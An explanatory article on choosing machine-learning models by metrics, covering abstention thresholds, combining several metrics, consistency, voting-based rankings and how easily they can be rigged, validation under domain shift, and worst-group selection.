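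Smaller models may hardly respond to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by less than one point, when it should have raised it. One version made inconsistent decisions on up to 40% of the questions, such as abstaining at one threshold but answering at a higher one.

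A model might fail here because it cannot tell how likely it is to be right. To rule this out, Moon gave the models that probability along with the rule and asked them only whether to answer. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.037. The models were apparently reacting to the option not to answer rather than to the penalty for a mistake.

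Results for larger models are mixed. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models with stated penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. A 100-point penalty makes answering worthwhile only above 99% confidence. Moon cites this work among studies in which stated penalties or thresholds only partly changed abstention. In another of these studies, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

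Moon's findings are evidence against the idea that models can already adjust their caution to a stated rule. But a developer who scores candidates with a penalty for errors will still tend to select the one that guesses less, whether or not it can adjust to the rule. Given Moon's results, a high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model abstains based on its confidence and the penalty.

Some evaluators adopted penalties or separate error rates in 2026. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested commercial systems that look up documents before answering. It deducted 4 points for each wrong answer, so answering raised a system's expected score only above 80% confidence. It did not tell the systems about the penalty, because it aimed to measure how they behave for ordinary customers. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reports hallucination rates in the November 2026 version of its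 AA-Omniscience benchmark, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026). Both are specialised tests of factual reliability. Kalai and colleagues had asked for penalties in the mainstream benchmarks, because a developer can easily ignore a separate hallucination score while guessing still raises the headline score.

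## Choosing models by several metrics

A second metric affects which model a developer keeps only if the developer has a rule for weighing it against the first. Four kinds of rule are common, and applying them to the same scores can lead to different choices.

### Four rules

In the earlier example, model A gets 99% of common cases right and 40% of rare ones, and model B gets 96% and 90%. We can add a model C that gets 97% and 70%.

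A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. Accuracy is one such sum, in which the weights are the shares of common and rare cases in the test. If the rare cases have weight r, C scores 97 − 27r. A still wins when r is below about 5.7%, and B wins above that. C never wins, because it beats B only when r is below 4.8% and beats A only when r is above 6.25%.

Another rule is to set a minimum standard on some metrics and maximise another. Ng calls the first kind of metric "satisficing" and the second "optimizing". For a device that wakes on a spoken command, Ng suggests minimising missed commands while allowing at most one false alarm every 24 hours. A developer who required 60% on rare cases, then maximised the score on common ones, would reject A and choose C. If the developer required 80%, only B would qualify.

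A developer can also compare models by their worst score, which is 40% for A, 90% for B and 70% for C. This works only if the scores share a scale. An accuracy of 90%, for example, cannot be ranked against a delay of 200 milliseconds.

The Pareto set contains every model for which no other model is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. A, B and C all belong to it. A fourth model with 95% and 85% would not, because B is better on both metrics.

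| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, with 5% rare cases | A |
| Equal weight for common and rare cases | B |
| Best on common cases, with at least 60% on rare ones | C |
| Best on common cases, with at least 80% on rare ones | B |
| Highest worst score | B |
| Pareto set | A, B and C |

The developer still has to choose the weights or the minimum score. A strict minimum is also sensitive to noise. With 500 rare cases in the test, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and a model whose true score is exactly 60% would fail a 60% minimum about half the time.

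### HELM's grid

In 2022, Stanford University researchers introduced the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) to report many metrics side by side. It had 16 core scenarios, such as summarising news articles, and seven kinds of metric: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. According to the systems-analysis.ru encyclopedia article *HELM Benchmark*, the researchers tested 30 models and covered 98 of the 112 combinations of scenario and metric. HELM raised the share of core scenarios for which the average model had results from 17.9% to 96%.

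OpenAI's text-davinci-002 had the best overall accuracy, robustness and fairness, so developers would have picked it whichever of these metrics they used. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), a simpler version released a year later, describes the original HELM as comprehensive but "quite heavyweight". It drops the robustness and fairness tests because their results correlated well with accuracy, and drops calibration because many newer models did not provide probabilities. It uses one accuracy metric per scenario and ranks models by mean win rate, which is how often a model beats another, averaged across scenarios.

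Correlated metrics add little when the aim is to rank a whole field of models. If two metrics have a correlation of 0.95, the first accounts for about 90% of the variation in the second. But a correlation across 30 very different models is weak evidence of how two models with similar accuracy compare, and the encyclopedia article reports that such models could respond differently to altered inputs. HELM's alterations were also mild, such as typos and changes of capitalisation, and could not show whether a model would still work on data from a new source.

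By 2025 some HELM leaderboards, such as Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), ranked models by a simple average. HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* states that volunteers have maintained the software since 1 June 2026 and that the leaderboards will receive no new evaluations.

### Costs and exchange rates

In 2020, Kawin Ethayarajh and Dan Jurafsky argued that leaderboards ignore drawbacks that users care about. In *Beyond Arrow* (2026), Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues summarise the criticism: the usual average reflects the value of a model's predictions but not the resources they require, such as model size or training time. A model that matches the second-best model's accuracy at a tenth of its size might be the best choice for most users, but an accuracy leaderboard would not rank it any higher for being small.

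Dynascore, which Ethayarajh and other researchers introduced in 2021, is meant to put accuracy and resource use on one scale. It estimates an exchange rate between accuracy and a resource such as memory by comparing how much each changes from one model on the leaderboard to the next. Users can then set their own weights.

Suppose A needs one gigabyte more memory than B, and models on the leaderboard have typically used two more gigabytes for each extra point of accuracy. With equal weights, the extra memory lowers A's score by half a point, which is more than its accuracy lead of 0.35 points, so B ranks first. If the rate were four gigabytes per point, the extra memory would lower A's score by only a quarter of a point, and A would rank first.

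The estimated rate describes the trade-offs in past models, which may have little to do with how much a gigabyte matters to a particular user. A phone maker may be unable to spare one, while a hospital with a large server may not care. New models can also change the rate, which could reverse the ranking of two older models whose scores have not changed.

A leaderboard can avoid choosing a rate for trading one metric against another by showing the Pareto frontier. Arena, the successor to Chatbot Arena, plots models' ratings against cost per task. In late 2026 it listed seven models on the frontier, from Gemini 4 Argon (rated 1,537, at 4 cents a task) to Granite 4.1 8B (rated 1,317, at about 1 cent). The chart left out 301 models because Arena lacked enough data on their costs, so some of those could also belong on the frontier.

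### Consistency

Accuracy on single tries also doesn't measure how consistent a model is. Suppose one model always fails the same 5% of questions, and another has a 5% chance of failing any question each time. Both are 95% accurate. If a user asks each question four times, the first model gets 95% of them right all four times, and the second only about 81%.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured consistency on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The researchers asked each model every question six times. If c of the six answers were right, they estimated the chance of four right answers in a row as

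C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to pick four answers from c. Five right answers out of six give an accuracy of 83% but a consistency of only 5/15, or 33%. To get a score for the whole family, they multiplied the results for its four questions, which estimates the chance of getting all 16 tries right.

The five best of 18 models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 85.8% on the family score. The table shows two of them and two lower-ranked models, with scores in per cent.

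| Model | Single try | Four tries at one question | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1 | 93.7 | 79.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |

Repeating the same question lowered the leading models' scores only slightly. Most of the drop came from requiring success on four different questions. If Gemini 4 Carbon's failures were independent across the four, its family score would be 0.938⁴, or about 77%, which is close to the 80.5% it actually scored. About 4 points of Claude Opus 5.5's shortfall came from refusals, which Kelly and colleagues counted as failures.

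The family score widened the gaps between models but hardly changed their order. Of the 153 pairs among the 18 models, only two swapped places, and in both pairs the single-try scores differed by less than a point. A developer choosing among these models would nearly always make the same choice with either metric. The family score is more useful for deciding whether any of them is reliable enough for a job.

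The choice of metric could also affect how a developer sets up a model. When Kelly and colleagues allowed Gemini 4 Carbon more reasoning, its chance of succeeding at least once in 16 tries stayed close to 100%, but its chance of succeeding every time rose from 63.1% to 80.5%. A developer who measured only whether the model succeeded at least once would see no reason to pay for the extra reasoning.

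These figures probably overstate how often the models fail at simple tasks in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model on an earlier panel had got wrong. Individual human testers also made mistakes, getting 90.8% of the original questions in the final set right.

### When metrics disagree

If no single metric matters most, a developer might compare models in pairs and prefer the one that does better on more metrics. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues found that this can produce a circular ranking, where the first model beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. The table shows results for three models on a test of formal logic, where faster and shorter answers are better.

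| Model | Accuracy | Time | Length of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 s | 1.17 bytes |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 s | 2.00 bytes |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 s | 1.00 byte |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model therefore loses to another on two of the three metrics. The researchers found a similar cycle, for some choice of models and metrics, in 51 of the 57 subjects they examined.

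Averaging each model's rank on the three metrics avoids circular rankings but makes the result depend on which other models are included. On a world history test, Claude 3 Opus ranked third overall among 15 models and GPT-3.5 ranked fifth. The researchers then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15. It was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Claude's speed rank without affecting GPT-3.5's. In the new overall ranking, GPT-3.5 was fourth and Claude fifth.

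The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that some problem of this kind is unavoidable. With three or more candidates, no voting rule can turn every possible set of rankings into a consistent overall ranking, follow unanimous preferences, compare any two candidates without regard to the others, and avoid giving one voter all the power.

The theorem covers every possible set of rankings, but real metrics often rank models similarly enough to avoid the problem. When Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues combined three versions of accuracy that differed only in how strictly they matched the answer, majority voting never produced a circular ranking. When they combined one accuracy metric with two efficiency metrics, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 81% of the time. Voting therefore works best when the metrics measure nearly the same thing, but extra metrics are least useful in that case.

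If the votes form a circle, the researchers suggest finding the smallest group of models that all beat every model outside it. The developer then chooses from that group by whatever matters most, such as accuracy. On 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning results, voting gave a full ranking for 40, a single winner for another 21, and only a shortlist for 18 of the remaining 19.

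### Diversity and stability

Combining scores from different tasks raises the same difficulties as combining metrics. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) measured how much model rankings differ between a benchmark's tasks, and how much trivial changes to the benchmark could alter its overall ranking. Benchmarks whose rankings differed more between tasks were also more sensitive to trivial changes, with a correlation of 0.96 across seven benchmarks that average scores and three artificial or single-task ones included for comparison.

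For benchmarks that average scores, the trivial change replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones. Replacing half the answers roughly halves the gaps between models on that task, just as halving the task's weight in the average would, so the experiment measures how much a ranking depends on its weights. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had diverse tasks, changing at most half the answers in any task could still move one of the 100 models about 45 places.

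Zhang and Hardt searched for the most damaging combination of changes, so ordinary changes would probably matter less. Some trade-off is also unavoidable, because the choice of weights can change the result only when tasks rank the models differently. Even SuperGLUE, whose leader depended on which tasks Dehghani and colleagues counted, was among the more stable benchmarks in Zhang and Hardt's study.

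An unstable ranking may reflect a real disagreement about which model is better. A developer could make a benchmark perfectly stable by copying one task a hundred times, but would learn nothing from the copies.

### How many datasets it takes to rig a ranking

The rule for combining scores also affects how easily a developer can cheat. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) treat datasets as voters and models as candidates, so training a model on a dataset's test questions is like bribing a voter. For each model in a ranking, they calculated the fewest datasets its developer would have to train on to rank it first.

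When the ranking uses average scores, the best strategy is to train on the datasets where the model has the most to gain. A model that trails the leader by an average of 5 points over 57 subjects needs 285 more points in total to catch up. If it scores 40% on each of its five worst subjects, perfect scores on those would add 300 points and put it first.

The researchers applied the calculation to two language-model benchmarks, MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) and BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models). The table shows how many datasets the median model needed. Under pairwise majority, a model must match or beat each rival on at least half the datasets.

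| Rule | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Mean win rate is hard to rig because it ignores the size of a win. If every rival scores 50% on a dataset, a model gets the same credit for scoring 100% as for scoring 51%, whereas the perfect score would raise its average much more.

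However, the median model is usually far from the top, and developers of strong models have more reason to cheat. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 44 models could take the lead after training on five tasks or fewer if the ranking used average scores. About 22 could do so under mean win rate and 15 under pairwise majority, so pairwise majority was safer than mean win rate for models close to the lead.

The calculation assumes that training on a dataset gives a perfect score on that dataset and doesn't lower scores on the others. Cheating would usually take more datasets than calculated, but the assumptions are the same for every rule, so the comparison is still useful. Win rates depend on which models are compared and can change a lot with small differences in score. HELM therefore chose average scores over mean win rate for a 2025 leaderboard, which by this analysis also made the ranking easier to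 rig.

*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) offers eight voting procedures as alternatives to averaging and reports that they are more robust than the average. No rule is best in every respect, though, because a model's mean win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison, and pairwise majority can produce cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

### The case for one number

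A benchmark influences design only if people use it. The Center for AI Safety calls it a "very bad idea" to refuse to average scores across a benchmark's categories, partly because nobody can remember a dozen slightly different numbers. It argues that a single flaw, such as being awkward to use, can prevent a benchmark from having any impact. HELM's developers replaced its grid with something simpler within about a year, which fits this argument, although cost and limited access to newer models were also reasons for the change.

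Using a single metric also limits how many teams can claim to have won. Suppose ten equally good teams compete on seven independent metrics. Each team has a 52% chance of coming first on at least one by luck, and can then advertise that result. The Pareto set rules out few models when there are many metrics. If 100 models have independent scores, on average about five of them are in the Pareto set with two metrics, 14 with three and 73 with seven. Real metrics are correlated, which makes the set smaller but also means that each extra metric adds less information.

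A clear loss on a benchmark can redirect a whole field. Quanta Magazine describes a 1987 DARPA benchmark on which the most advanced AI systems for transcribing speech could not outperform "dumb" statistical methods. If the benchmark had used seven metrics, supporters of the losing approach might have found one that favoured it. In 2012, neural networks won clearly on ImageNet's single score, and the field turned towards them.

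In the conference talk *The emerging science of benchmarks*, Hardt (2024) calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and the keystone that holds the research community together. Hardt thinks they are broken but fixable. Hardt's work suggests that flawed benchmarks could still drive so much progress because researchers need only a correct ranking of models to decide which ideas to build on. ImageNet's ranking carried over well to other datasets, and when Zhang and Hardt split ImageNet into 20 smaller tasks, the ranking barely changed under heavy label noise.

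A single number also gives developers less to overfit to, as Allouah and Duchi's attacks showed.

These are good reasons to settle on one ranking rule in advance, but the rule need not be accuracy. Ng's approach, which sets minimum standards and then maximises one metric, produces a single ranking, as does a score that deducts points for wrong answers. The Center for AI Safety recommends building variety into the test, such as several kinds of attack or questions from different writers, so that a model cannot get a high average by exploiting one quirk. This works only if the average gives the important cases enough weight, which it did not in the test that ranked A above B.

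### Do extra metrics change what people build?

HELM changed what researchers measured, but its results do not show that any developer built a different model because of it. Arena's price chart does not show this either, and developers had commercial reasons to make models cheaper even without it.

*Humanity's First Exam* is too recent to have affected the models it tested. The share of questions that Anthropic's Claude Fable answered correctly on all 16 tries rose from 49.7% in version 5.1 to 73.7% in version 5.2, but both versions came out before the exam. Anthropic may have been tracking consistency in some other way, or the increase may have been a side effect of general improvements to the model.

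The driving planner UniAD offers more direct evidence. Its final step lowered the collision rate, the second standard metric, but increased road-edge crossings. If the metric prompted that step, it changed the design but replaced one kind of driving error with another.

AI agents that search for models by score would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could give the same agent the same data and computing budget in every run, but tell it to maximise accuracy alone in some runs and to maximise accuracy while meeting a minimum standard on rare cases in others. They could then compare the resulting models on new data. Any consistent difference would come from the selection rule. The test would not show how human developers respond to an extra metric in a results table, because developers can ignore it.

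## Choosing models on shifted data and by the worst group

Extra metrics reveal little about how a model will perform at a new hospital if they are all calculated on scans from the old ones. A developer can instead measure accuracy on shifted data, or keep the same data and score the model only on the group it handles worst. Both methods depend on a guess about where people will use the model, and a poor guess can lead to a worse choice of model than ordinary validation would.

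### Four places to get validation data

Researchers use "domain" to mean data from one source, such as one hospital or one wildlife camera. Suppose a developer has labelled scans from four hospitals and wants a model for a fifth.

The simplest procedure is training-domain validation. The developer sets aside some scans from each of the four hospitals, pools them, and keeps the candidate with the highest accuracy on the pool. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) points out that this assumes the new domain resembles the old ones. It cites a theorem that bounds a model's error in a new domain by its error in the training domains plus a measure of how much the domains differ, so the bound is reassuring only if that difference is small.

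In leave-one-domain-out validation, the developer trains four models with each candidate setting, leaving out a different hospital each time, and tests each model on the hospital left out. The developer then uses the setting with the best average score to train a final model on all four hospitals. This method assumes that the four hospitals and the fifth all come from one wider population of hospitals. It also selects only a setting, so the final model itself has not been tested on an unfamiliar hospital. This matters because D'Amour and colleagues found that copies of a network with the same settings can differ a lot on shifted data.

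With a separate shifted validation set, the developer trains on three hospitals and uses the fourth only to choose between models. The scores are for the trained models themselves, so the developer can also use them to choose between checkpoints or random seeds. But the model never learns from the fourth hospital, and the choice depends on how closely that one hospital resembles the fifth.

The last option is to validate on labelled scans from the fifth hospital. Researchers call this an oracle, because a method meant for unfamiliar domains should not have access to labelled data from them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use it to estimate how much better selection could get, but do not accept it as a way to benchmark methods. They limited each method to 20 oracle scores, one per setting, and did not use the scores to choose between checkpoints.

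### What DomainBed found

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a set of tests called DomainBed to compare training methods under the same selection rules. They took seven image datasets, held out one domain at a time, and tried nine methods with 20 random settings each. They repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

One of the nine methods was plain training, which minimises the average error over all the training examples. Most of the others are meant to make a network rely on features that work in every domain. For example, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features for which the same final classifier works best in each domain. The table shows percentage accuracy in the hidden domains.

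| | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST: plain training | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| Colored MNIST: IRM | 51.8 | 36.3 | 70.2 |
| Wildlife cameras: plain training | 47.2 | 46.2 | 52.7 |
| Average of seven datasets: plain training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| Average of seven datasets: IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |

No method beat plain training's average by more than one point under any of the three rules. Plain training also beat the best published results on four of the datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that their larger network, altered copies of the training pictures and careful tuning explain this, and say that rival methods might improve with the same changes. Their result shows how easily researchers can mistake better tuning for a better method, though it does not refute the earlier papers. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a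 method for unfamiliar domains is incomplete unless its designers also specify how to choose its settings.

The choice of rule changed which method looked better. With training-domain validation, IRM averaged a point lower than plain training, but with the oracle it averaged slightly higher. That lead came entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, IRM trailed by an average of 1.8 points even with the oracle.

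### Why Colored MNIST gave such different results

Colored MNIST is an artificial dataset of coloured handwritten digits, in which a model must classify each digit as low (0–4) or high (5–9). A quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so a model that uses only shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Colour is a shortcut that matches the label in 90% of examples in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the third.

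When the 10% domain is the hidden one, colour gives the right answer for 85% of the training data. Validation on the training domains therefore favours a model that uses colour, which then gets 10% right in the hidden domain. When either of the other domains is hidden, colour is usually right in one training domain and usually wrong in the other, so shape predicts the label better and accuracy can reach 75%. The average of 10, 75 and 75 is about 53%, close to the 52.0% achieved with plain training.

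Leave-one-domain-out validation has a different problem here because it leaves only one domain to train on. Suppose the 90% domain is hidden. A network trained on the 80% domain learns to use colour and gets about 10% right on the 10% domain. A network trained on the 10% domain learns the opposite colour rule and gets about 20% right on the 80% domain. A setting that makes the network learn almost nothing scores about 50% on both, so it is selected. If the same happens when the 80% domain is hidden, and the network still uses colour when the 10% domain is hidden, the average is (50 + 50 + 10)/3, or about 37%, which is close to the 34.2% that plain training scored.

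This one dataset accounts for most of the gap between the two rules. On the other six, plain training averaged 69.5% with training-domain validation and 68.7% with leave-one-domain-out. DomainBed is therefore good evidence against rotating through two contradictory domains, but only weak evidence against shifted validation in general. The oracle's 5.5-point advantage on the wildlife cameras suggests that a better selection rule could still raise accuracy considerably.

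### A test on new combinations

In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) tried a separate shifted validation set. Their networks had to name two attributes of a pictured object, such as its colour and shape, and the test used combinations missing from the training data. For example, a network might have seen blue spheres and red cubes but no blue cubes.

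The study compared rules for choosing a checkpoint across more than 3,600 networks. One rule used accuracy on a random tenth of the training data (ID validation), and another used accuracy on a combination kept out of training (OOD validation). The study compared the chosen checkpoint's test accuracy with the best the same network reached at any point in training.

Checkpoints chosen by ID validation scored on average 9.26 points below the best checkpoint, and those chosen by OOD validation scored 9.97 points below. A weighted mix of the two was no better than ID validation alone. The 0.71-point difference is small compared with the 9 points lost under either rule, so it gives little reason to prefer ID validation. The OOD set also contained only one combination of attributes. A network that recognises blue cubes may still fail on green cylinders, and a validation set of blue cubes cannot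 reveal this, whatever its size.

### When a shifted score is the better guide

A validation score is useful for choosing a model if it tends to be higher for candidates that do better in the new domain. A simple calculation shows how this depends on the number of validation domains. Let A be the variance between candidates in their average accuracy over all possible domains. Let B be the variance of the further ups and downs of each candidate from one domain to another. If those ups and downs are independent and the test sets are large, the correlation between a candidate's average score on m validation domains and its accuracy in a new one is

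A / √((A + B/m)(A + B))

Suppose the candidates' averages have a standard deviation of 1 point and the ups and downs one of 2 points, so A is 1 and B is 4. The table shows the correlation and, for 20 candidates, how much better the chosen model is expected to do in the new domain than one picked at random.

| Validation domains | Correlation | Expected gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.8 |
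| 4 | 0.32 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 0.40 | 1.7 |

If ID accuracy has a correlation of 0.3 with accuracy in the new domain, choosing models by ID accuracy gains 1.3 points. This is more than the gain from choosing by accuracy on one shifted domain, and about the same as the gain from using four. Choosing by ID accuracy also leaves all the domains available for training. But if the correlation is near zero or negative, as it was for some of the shifts discussed earlier, choosing by accuracy on even one shifted domain works better.

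This could explain why studies disagree. Camposampiero and colleagues had only one validation combination, and Colored MNIST had only two training domains, so their scores on shifted data were poor guides for choosing models. In the COGS experiments, the in-distribution score was little help because it was already close to perfect.

The number of domains a developer can set aside varies a lot. In WILDS, a collection of realistic shifts by Koh and colleagues, the wildlife pictures come from 323 cameras and the computer code from 8,421 repositories, but the tissue images come from only five hospitals. Setting aside two hospitals therefore removes a much larger share of the training data than setting aside 16 cameras.

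The calculation also assumes that the validation domains and the new one belong to the same population. Koh and colleagues warn that robustness to one kind of shift may not carry over to another. They cite models that were robust to artificially corrupted pictures but not to pictures from a different dataset. They also cite a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images. A model chosen for its accuracy on artificially blurred scans may therefore be no more accurate than the alternatives at a new hospital.

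Some shifts barely lower performance. Koh and colleagues left several datasets out of WILDS for this reason, including road scenes from different places and Yelp reviews by different users. WILDS is therefore useful for studying harmful shifts, but it cannot show how common such shifts are.

### Choosing by the worst group

Sometimes a developer knows which groups will appear in the data a model is used on, but not in what proportions. To choose by worst-group accuracy, the developer labels each validation example with its group, works out every candidate's accuracy in each group, and keeps the candidate with the highest accuracy in its worst group.

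The case for this rule is a simple inequality. If group g makes up a share βg of the cases in use and the model gets a share ag of them right, its accuracy is

Σ βg × ag ≥ the smallest ag

The worst-group score is therefore the lowest accuracy the model can have under any mixture of the groups. In the earlier example, it was 40% for model A and 90% for model B. This guarantee no longer holds if a new group appears or the cases within a group change. Choosing by the worst-group score can also be too cautious. A developer who knows that rare cases will stay at 5% and considers every error equally bad should still choose A.

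*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trained over 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical data. It cites an earlier study by Idrissi and colleagues, in which choosing models by average accuracy without group labels reduced worst-group accuracy by over 20%. Its own comparison, on six datasets, used different metrics to decide when to stop training. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy using each metric lost, compared with an oracle that picked the best stopping point for the worst group.

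| Metric used to choose | Average of six datasets | CheXpert (chest X-rays) | MetaShift (cats and dogs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Average of the classes' accuracies | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 | 30.9 | 1.9 |

Worst-class accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy on any one class, where a class is all the examples with the same correct answer, such as "ill" or "healthy". It needs no group labels, only the correct answers that validation examples already have. Yang and colleagues call it surprisingly effective.

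It probably works because the worst-performing group often belongs to a rare class. In CelebA, for instance, blond men are rare and so are blond people in general, so a model that performs poorly on blond people will also perform poorly on blond men. In MetaShift, where the classes are not badly unbalanced, the choice of metric hardly mattered.

Like overall accuracy, worst-class accuracy can hide a weak group inside a large class. On CelebA, choosing models by worst-class accuracy lost 5 points of worst-group accuracy, the largest such loss among the six datasets. Choosing by overall accuracy was still worse there, losing 18.6 points.

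### What the worst group costs

Improving a model's accuracy on its worst group can make the model worse in other ways. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy often had lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct, such as the share of patients flagged as ill who are ill.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. One model flags 60 ill patients and 20 healthy ones, while another flags 85 ill patients and 130 healthy ones.

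| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 94.0% | 85.5% |
| Worst-class accuracy | 60.0% | 85.0% |
| Precision | 75.0% | 39.5% |

The second model has higher worst-class accuracy. It misses far fewer ill patients, but most of the people it flags are healthy. Which model is better depends on how bad a missed illness is compared with a needless follow-up test. Neither accuracy score takes this into account, so a hospital might set a minimum precision before choosing by worst-class accuracy.

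The methods in the study also helped with only some kinds of shift. They improved worst-group accuracy over plain training when the training data contained a shortcut or had far more examples of some classes than others, but not when the test contained groups that were absent from training. Choosing a model by its accuracy on the worst known group therefore does not protect against poor accuracy on new groups.

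### When developers have to guess the groups

Group labels are often missing because nobody has recorded, or even noticed, the feature that matters. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested methods for correcting networks that rely on shortcuts, using both true and guessed labels. They guessed the labels with SpRAy, a technique that clusters pictures by which parts a network relied on. The clusters rarely matched the true groups until the researchers drew the boundaries by hand. For four of the nine dataset versions, they could not get usable labels.

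The Follicles dataset contains microscope pictures of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth. A model should tell the stages apart by the layers of cells, but it can use size as a shortcut because growing follicles are usually larger. The guessed labels were correct for 63% to 97% of the pictures, depending on the group.

Delzer and Bender chose models by average group accuracy, which gives every group equal weight, rather than by the worst group. With guessed labels, they found no meaningful relationship between the validation and test scores of the 20 highest-scoring candidates for one correction method, RR-ClArC. They wrote that selecting a model this way was basically as arbitrary as picking one at random. The chosen model had an average group accuracy of 68.8% on the test, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. With true labels, the method reached 79.8%.

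This failure appeared for only one method on one dataset. With the same guessed labels, three other methods still improved on the uncorrected network, though two of them improved less than with true labels. The guessed labels also guided the correction itself, so bad selection may not explain the whole loss on Follicles. The evidence for bad selection is clearer on a set of celebrity photographs, where one of the top 20 candidates trained with guessed labels would have done about as well as the best model with true labels, but selection on the mislabelled validation set favoured a worse one.

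### Too few examples

Even perfect labels are of little use if a group is tiny. In eight of their nine dataset versions, Delzer and Bender used a validation set with only two examples from each rare group, to imitate fields such as medicine where data are scarce.

If a rare group is represented by only two examples, a model that gets 30% of the group right has a 9% chance of getting both examples right. If a developer tries 40 such models and their errors are independent, there is a 98% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. A model that gets 90% of the group right will miss at least one of the two examples 19% of the time. Delzer and Bender found that methods with few settings to tune gave steadier results, and suggest this was because those methods offered fewer chances to pick a lucky model.

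Fifty examples are better than two but still not many. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, its score on 50 examples has a standard error of about 5.7 points, so the score could easily be anywhere from 69% to 91%. Cutting the standard error to 2 points takes 400 examples.

Taking the lowest of several scores adds the opposite bias, making a model look worse than it is. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of ten groups, and each group has 50 examples, its lowest score will be about 71% on average. Dividing the data into more groups can reveal a real weakness, but it also produces more groups that look weak by chance. Developers should therefore choose the groups before looking at the scores.

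### How researchers exploited a shifted benchmark

Researchers can also design models to score well on a particular shifted test. VQA-CP tests models on questions about pictures. Its designers grouped the questions in an existing dataset by their first few words, such as "Is there a", and by their answers, then rearranged the examples so that the usual answer to each kind of question differed between training and test. A model that had learned only to answer "yes" to questions beginning "Is there a" would do badly.

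The answers in VQA-CP changed too regularly between training and test. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) found that answers common in one tended to be rare in the other. Most of the published methods it examined used some knowledge of how the designers had built the test. Many were also tuned on the test set itself, because VQA-CP had no official validation set.

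To show how far this could go, they wrote a program that did not use the picture. It read the first few words of the question and picked an answer at random, favouring answers that had been rare in training. If "no" is right 90% of the time, answering "no" at random 90% of the time gives an accuracy of 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. The table shows accuracy in per cent. "Open" questions are those with answers other than yes, no or a number.

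| | Yes/no, shifted test | Yes/no, ID data | Open, shifted test | Open, ID data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trained model | 43.0 | 79.5 | 44.0 | 55.7 |
| Inverted guessing | 83.3 | 55.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained model with its top answer removed | 82.4 | 44.1 | 22.3 | 20.9 |

The best published method in the comparison answered 72.8% of the yes/no questions correctly, about ten percentage points below the guessing program. Removing a trained model's top-ranked answer worked almost as well as guessing. Neither trick improves a model's understanding of pictures, and both lower its accuracy on in-distribution data.

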